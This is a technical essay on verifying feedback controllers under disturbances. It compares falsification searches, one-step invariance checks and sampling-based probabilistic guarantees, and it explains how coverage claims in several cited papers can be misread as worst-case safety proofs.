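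Random disturbances can come close to the worst case when only a few of them have to match the worst-case sequence. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a controller that learns an unknown parameter of its system during the run. The disturbances lie between -1 and 1. In the worst case, the first disturbance moves the state to 1 without revealing anything about the parameter. The controller then acts on a wrong estimate, and the state jumps to 6 if the uncertainty in the parameter is 5. This jump reveals the parameter, and the controller keeps the state between -1 and 1 from then on.

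The state that reaches 6 equals five times the first disturbance plus the second. If the parameter has its most harmful value and the disturbances are independent and uniform, this state is above 5 or below −5 in about one run in twenty. A few hundred random runs would reveal most of the danger because the worst case depends on two disturbances rather than fifty.

### Searching for a harmful sequence

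Trying every combination of a few values per step is impractical. Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitive State-Space Exploration*, note that dividing the input set into two parts gives 2ᴺ signals for N steps, or more than 10¹⁵ for fifty steps. Their method instead grows a tree of simulated runs that spreads through the state space. When a run comes close to the unsafe region, the method estimates how far small changes to all its inputs could move it and checks whether any such change would make it unsafe.

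In one test, on a linear system with 200 state variables, the method detected a violation after about 125 iterations, in two seconds. The same tree search without the estimate found none in 50,000 iterations. The benefit was smaller for a system with ten state variables, where the method took 7,653 iterations and the search without the estimate took 11,090. The estimate is exact for linear systems, but for nonlinear ones it ignores higher-order effects, so the analyst has to simulate a suspected violation to confirm it.

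Other methods search without knowing the system's equations. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a tool that learns a model from recorded runs, uses optimal control to find an input that causes a failure in the model, and then tries that input on the actual system. Even if the system does not fail, the new run improves the model. On the selected benchmarks, the tool needed about as many experiments as its competitors or fewer. Its optimizer finds only local solutions, and it failed on some problems with strongly nonlinear dynamics.

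Random sampling can serve as a search method if the results of one batch guide the next. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) simulates many random disturbance sequences and combines them, giving more weight to the harmful ones. Kavraki and Vardi (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, treat the search as route planning with a failure as the destination, and report that this takes fewer inputs than trying samples one after another. Both approaches look for a harmful run and do not estimate its probability. If they find none, the loop may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

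### Checking one step instead of fifty

An analyst can avoid searching over sequences by checking a single step, as in the proof that the example loop stays between -1 and 1. If no allowed disturbance can take the state from inside a set to outside it in one step, no sequence of allowed disturbances can either. The check involves only one state and one disturbance at a time, however long the run is.

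Violations of this condition are also much easier to find by sampling. The example loop can leave the interval from -0.9 to 0.9, because a state of 0.9 and a disturbance of 0.1 lead to 0.91. If the analyst draws the state uniformly from the interval and the disturbance uniformly between its bounds, about one pair in 3,200 breaks the condition. But fewer than one in ten billion fifty-step runs with independent uniform disturbances end outside the interval.

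Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use such a condition to train a neural controller together with the set it should keep the state in. In each training round, they draw states and disturbances uniformly, then follow the gradient to pairs that come closer to breaking the condition or break it by more. They then adjust both the controller and the set in response to these counterexamples. After training, the sound verifier α,β-CROWN checks the condition for every state in the set and every allowed disturbance, so the guarantee does not depend on the samples.

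In two numerical examples, the method certified regions up to 78 times as large as those from a conventional method that Junnarkar and colleagues derived for comparison. The hard part is finding a suitable set. If a state and disturbance break the condition, the loop may still be safe, because it may never reach that state from its actual starting points. A different set might pass the check with the same controller.

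### When disturbances agree

Supporters of sampling can reply that real disturbances are rarely coordinated. Turbulence doesn't depend on what would most harm the controller's performance. If independent uniform draws describe turbulence correctly, a probability below 10⁻⁷ of ending above 0.7 is a good reason to ignore that region for most purposes, and a designer who guards against it may give up performance without any real benefit.

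But disturbances can push in the same direction at every step without anyone coordinating them, as a steady wind or a sensor with a constant error does. If the sensor in the example loop reads 0.5 too low, the controller adds an unneeded 0.05 to the state at every step, and the state settles near 0.5 even without wind. Camera-based controllers can have the same problem, because successive images are usually similar and a network that makes an error on one is likely to make a similar error on the next.

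An adversary can also coordinate disturbances with very little knowledge. In the example loop, it can produce the worst case by always pushing in the same direction, without knowing anything about the controller. In the rotating loop, it has to time its pushes correctly, but it can work out the timing by watching the state.

A small chance of such agreement can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose the gusts in the example loop are independent and uniform in 99.9% of runs, and a steady wind of random strength replaces them in the remaining 0.1%. The probability of ending above 0.7 is then about 0.00015, more than a thousand times the bound for independent draws alone. A simulator that includes the steady wind should produce about three endings above 0.7 in 20,000 runs, while one that omits it would probably produce none in a million.

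Flight records can help an analyst judge whether gusts are independent. The analyst sums the recorded disturbances over ten-step stretches and compares the variance of these sums with the variance of a single disturbance. The ratio is 10 for independent disturbances with the same variance and 100 for disturbances that stay constant within each stretch. Subtracting each flight's average first would remove the steady wind from the data. Even a ratio close to 10 is weak evidence about conditions that occur in one flight in a thousand, unless the records cover several thousand flights.

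## How probabilistic claims are misread as worst-case claims

Readers may mistake a probabilistic result for a proof about every disturbance, even when the analyst has chosen a realistic distribution and calculated ε correctly. Coverage claims and worst-case claims share terms such as "reachable set", "guarantee" and "safe", and authors tend to drop ε and β when they summarise. In some papers the theorem is correct but the abstract or a caption encourages the confusion. Other papers warn against it.

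### An estimate that leaves out reachable states

The theorem behind a claim such as "The sampled reachable set avoids the obstacle" bounds only the probability that a new run ends outside the sampled set. The claim can be misread as saying that the system cannot hit the obstacle. In the example loop, the interval from -0.34 to 0.34 satisfies the coverage claim with ε = 0.01, but the state can reach 0.995. Liu and colleagues warn that missing an improbable but large region may lead to "an incorrect reachable-set certificate".

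In their abstract, Mejia and colleagues define reachability analysis as a way to determine "all possible states that a system acting under uncertainty may reach", but they also call their own guarantees probabilistic, so the abstract is not misleading. Their later description of the Duffing oscillator is misleading. Their estimate has a hole that none of the 156,626 samples entered, and they describe it as "correctly analyzed as an area which the chaotic system does not reach". With that many samples, runs that end in the hole are probably rare or impossible. But their theorem, with ε = 0.05, allows up to one run in twenty to end outside the estimate, and the paper contains no separate calculation to show that the hole is empty.

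Devonport and Arcak (2019) write in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification and Monte Carlo* that a reachable set computed from samples "can be at best only probabilistically accurate". They define an ε-accurate reachable set as a smallest set with probability 1-ε. They prove that the smallest box around the sampled states contains such a set, with confidence 1-β, after (2n/ε) ln(2n/β) runs, where n is the number of state variables.

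Devonport and Arcak call this box an "overapproximation", which can mislead a reader who skips the definition. Unlike a sound over-approximation, their box may leave out reachable states, because the set it contains may itself leave some out. In their terms, the interval from -0.34 to 0.34 over-approximates a 0.01-accurate reachable set of the example loop.

Their main example is a powered leg brace that helps its wearer stand up. They ran 7,554 simulations with different body measurements, for ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, and drew boxes around the wearer's centre of mass. The caption gives ε and β, but it calls the boxes "reachable set overapproximations" without the words "ε-accurate".

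At the end of the movement, the sampled box has less than a sixth of the area of a box from an earlier, non-sampling method, and Devonport and Arcak conclude that sampling is less conservative. But every sampled state is reachable, so the smallest box around the samples always fits inside the smallest box around the whole reachable set. If the earlier boxes are sound for the same range of measurements, they contain every reachable state, so the sampled boxes would be no larger even if they missed many of those states.

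### Probability read as a share of the set

Some authors describe coverage as a share of the reachable set or of the system's behaviours. In the introduction to their 2026 comparison of sampling methods, Dietrich and colleagues write that these methods give guarantees on "the portion of the true reachable set captured". This differs from the violation probability, which they define correctly in their equations. The interval from -0.34 to 0.34 contains 99% of the probability but only 34% of the reachable set's length.

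Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for control engineers, that statistical verification allows checking "a 1 - δ fraction of the system behaviors", where δ is the failure probability. A thousand simulations check only a thousand of infinitely many behaviours, but they support a statement about the probability that the next one fails.

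Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test sets of starting states that a neural network has labelled safe. Their theorem holds for any sampling distribution over such a set, but they explain it as a bound on the fraction of the set that is unsafe. That explanation is correct if the analyst samples uniformly by volume. Suppose the set is a disc of radius 1, and starts more than 0.9 from the centre are unsafe. If the analyst draws the distance from the centre and the direction uniformly, the probability of an unsafe start is 10%, but the unsafe ring makes up 19% of the area.

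### A test without violations

People easily mistake a test in which no run failed for proof that no run can fail. A controller that fails on average once in a million runs has about a 99% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a failure.

Lin and Bansal's main example has three simulated cars that must not collide. They first used an earlier method that accepts a set only if none of its samples are unsafe. The resulting set had a volume of 0.56 and a guaranteed safety level of 99.999%, which takes about 3.7 million clean runs at their β of 10⁻¹⁶. They then allowed some unsafe samples, which increased the volume to 0.81 and lowered the level to 99.974%. Both sets have a positive ε, about 10⁻⁵ for the smaller and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the larger, so neither is proven to be completely safe. A reader who takes a clean test for a proof would wrongly think that they gave up certainty for a larger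 set.

Dietrich and colleagues identify a different mistake in the same paper, where Lin and Bansal used the number of observed violations to set the error rate of a conformal guarantee. Their scenario theorem still gives a valid ε for a set fixed before the test.

### What "distribution-free" leaves open

The term "distribution-free guarantee" means only that the analyst need not know the distribution behind the data, which Devonport and Arcak note is generally unknown. An engineer might misread it as a promise that the guarantee holds under any operating conditions.

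The summary of the survey by Lindemann and colleagues is easier to misread. According to the summary, conformal prediction "requires no assumptions on learned models and underlying data distributions". The survey's first lemma, however, assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are independent and come from the same distribution. The two statements are compatible if the summary refers only to the distribution's shape, but someone who reads only the summary would not learn that the new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), a paper on image recognition, warns explicitly that such guarantees "need not hold under distribution shift".

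In the example loop with independent uniform disturbances, split conformal prediction gave a threshold of about 0.26 for 95% coverage. If the wind in service instead keeps one uniformly drawn value for the whole run, only 26% of runs end within that threshold. Tests by Huang and colleagues showed that replacing the controller can have a similar effect.

### Average coverage and coverage from each start

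A coverage of 95% is an average over starting points, and the chance of staying in R can differ from one start to another. Suppose a depot has 20 launch pads and its drones use them equally often. Every flight from 19 of the pads stays in R, and every flight from the twentieth leaves it. Coverage is then 95% overall but zero for flights from the twentieth pad.

More runs pooled from all the pads would only confirm the 95% figure, which doesn't show that all the violations come from one pad. An analyst who recorded where each run started would notice this.

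*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes the same problem with two groups, one with too little coverage and the other with too much. The book gives methods that guarantee coverage within a large group chosen in advance, but shows that some stronger guarantees are impossible without further assumptions. For robots, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) notes that coverage that holds on average can fail badly for state-action pairs that are rare in the calibration data. It also cites a proof that no finite number of samples can guarantee exact coverage for every such pair, unless the prediction set contains every possible outcome.

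As a compromise, the paper divides the states and actions into groups and calibrates a separate threshold for each, which requires enough data from every group. At the depot, a holdout test with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05 needs at least 59 clean runs per pad. If the 95% confidence has to apply to all 20 pads at once, the analyst can divide β by 20, which raises the number to 117 per pad, or 2,340 in total. A few runs from the bad pad would be enough to identify it.

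The difference affects proofs as well as summaries. The theorem of Ma and colleagues assumes coverage from each initial state, but their calibration establishes coverage only on average over initial states. They also describe their results as lower bounds on safety "with respect to the entire initial state space". The bound is a single probability for a state drawn at random, but a reader could take that phrase as a guarantee for every state in the space.

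### Confidence mistaken for the probability of safety

Because β is usually tiny, 1-β is the most impressive number in a PAC guarantee and the one readers are most likely to remember, but it describes the batch of samples, not the system. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) illustrates an unlucky batch with four draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1: 0, 0.01, -0.02 and 0.02. A standard 95% prediction interval computed from them runs from about -0.06 to 0.06, and only about 5% of new draws would fall inside it.

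Mejia and colleagues confuse the two probabilities in their largest example, a simulated quadrotor that flies a clover-leaf pattern in turbulence around a forbidden cylinder. They adjusted the controller until the estimated set no longer touched the cylinder, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, and concluded that the quadrotor avoids the cylinder "with near certainty". Only the confidence in the estimate is that high. The theorem allows one run in twenty to leave the estimated set and does not rule out that those runs hit the cylinder. If they all did, the chance of 100 flights without a collision would be 0.6%.

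They also increased the turbulence until the estimated set touched the cylinder. They describe the last setting before that as "the most extreme disturbance conditions" in which the quadrotor can fly the pattern without reaching the cylinder. This wording is also misleading, because it implies that the quadrotor avoids the cylinder in every run, when the result is about at least 95% of runs.

Ma and colleagues' theorem includes 1-β as a factor in its lower bound on the probability of safety and does not state confidence separately. Multiplying by 1-β lowers the bound but does not guarantee that it holds, because the bound still depends on which initial states the analyst drew. Suppose the predictions are perfect and the controller is safe from half of its initial states. If 20 sampled states are all safe, the formula with β = 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.65, although the true probability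 is 0.5. A separate confidence statement would account for the chance of drawing such a sample, which here is about one in a million.

Ma and colleagues' experiments used 2,000 initial states, β = 0.05 and a 10% probability that a run strays further than the calibrated distance. These settings also limit the theorem's bound to 0.83, even if every initial state passes the check.

Ma and colleagues write that their method enforces "hard safety constraints", but they also say that guaranteeing perfect safety is impractical. In their experiments, "hard" seems to mean that a single violation counts as a failure and ends the run. A reader who takes "hard" to mean "never violated" would overlook that the theorem allows violations in up to 17% of runs.

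### Convergence with unlimited samples

A proof that an estimate converges to the reachable set does not show how close the estimate is after the number of runs the analyst has drawn. In the example loop with independent uniform disturbances, the highest sampled state converges to 0.995 but is typically still about 0.68 after a billion runs.

Devonport and Arcak begin their abstract with two methods for estimating reachable sets "with probabilistic guarantees". The first uses the box around the samples as the estimate. The second trains a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its uncertainty, to separate safe starting states from unsafe ones. After each simulation, they run the next one where the model is most likely to be wrong. They tested the second method on a car that has to brake behind another, a problem with an exact solution, and plotted the estimates from 50 and 200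 simulations against the true boundary. They report that the estimates converge to that boundary.

Results from two sample sizes on one problem are encouraging, but they do not prove convergence or bound the error after 200 simulations. Devonport and Arcak list a probabilistic guarantee for the Gaussian process as future work in their conclusion. The opening of the abstract is therefore too strong, although a later sentence attributes the guarantee to the box method alone.

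*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* claims coverage within each group for a finite number of samples, but only approximate coverage in each individual state as the number of samples grows.

### When a sound analysis fails to prove safety

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed proof as evidence that the system is likely to fail. The crudest interval calculation for the example loop gave a radius of 116, so it could not rule out the loop reaching an unsafe region that starts at 2. Yet the loop never reaches that region, so the probability of failure is zero under every disturbance distribution within the bounds.

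A published comparison by Mejia and colleagues shows this in a benchmark that models a molecular network in cells with seven state variables. A sound tool based on the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL computed fairly precise sets for two small ranges of initial states, but for a range of 0.1 in each direction, its sets grew out of control from about time 7 in a simulation that ended at time 20. The sampled runs from the same range stayed close together. Mejia and colleagues correctly attribute the growth to the tool, and the samples support this, since divergence in most runs would have been visible.

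Lindemann and colleagues describe another source of inconclusive results. A monitor that checks a running system has data from only part of the run, so its result may be that the specification is "neither satisfied nor violated". This result gives no probability for either outcome.

A confirmed failure shows only that failure is possible, not how likely it is. A constant disturbance of 0.1 takes the example loop above 0.9, but under independent uniform disturbances fewer than one run in ten billion ends above that value. An engineer has to choose a disturbance distribution to find out how often the loop fails, and has to prove a bound to rule out failure.

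### An ambiguous claim rewritten

A report on the example loop might contain this sentence:

> In 1,500 simulations with disturbances between -0.1 and 0.1, the state stayed between -0.5 and 0.5, so this is the reachable set with 99.9999999% confidence.

A reader could take it to mean that no disturbance within the limits can push the state beyond 0.5, or that the controller fails once in a billion runs. Neither follows from the simulations. A version that the holdout theorem supports is longer:

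The loop starts at x(0) = 0 and runs for 50 steps. Each disturbance is uniform between -0.1 and 0.1 and independent of the others. The analyst chose the interval from -0.5 to 0.5 before the test, and 1,500 independent runs all ended inside it. With confidence 1-β, where β = 10⁻⁹, a new run from the same distribution ends outside the interval with probability at most ε = 0.014.

The new version uses "ended" because the test covered only step 50, and a run could leave the interval earlier and come back. It also avoids the term "reachable set", since the state can reach 0.995. It names the single initial state to make clear that the probability averages over disturbances but not over initial states.

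The words about independence matter most, because the original sentence would describe the disturbances equally well if each run drew one disturbance uniformly and kept it for all 50 steps. In that case, about half of the runs would end outside the interval.
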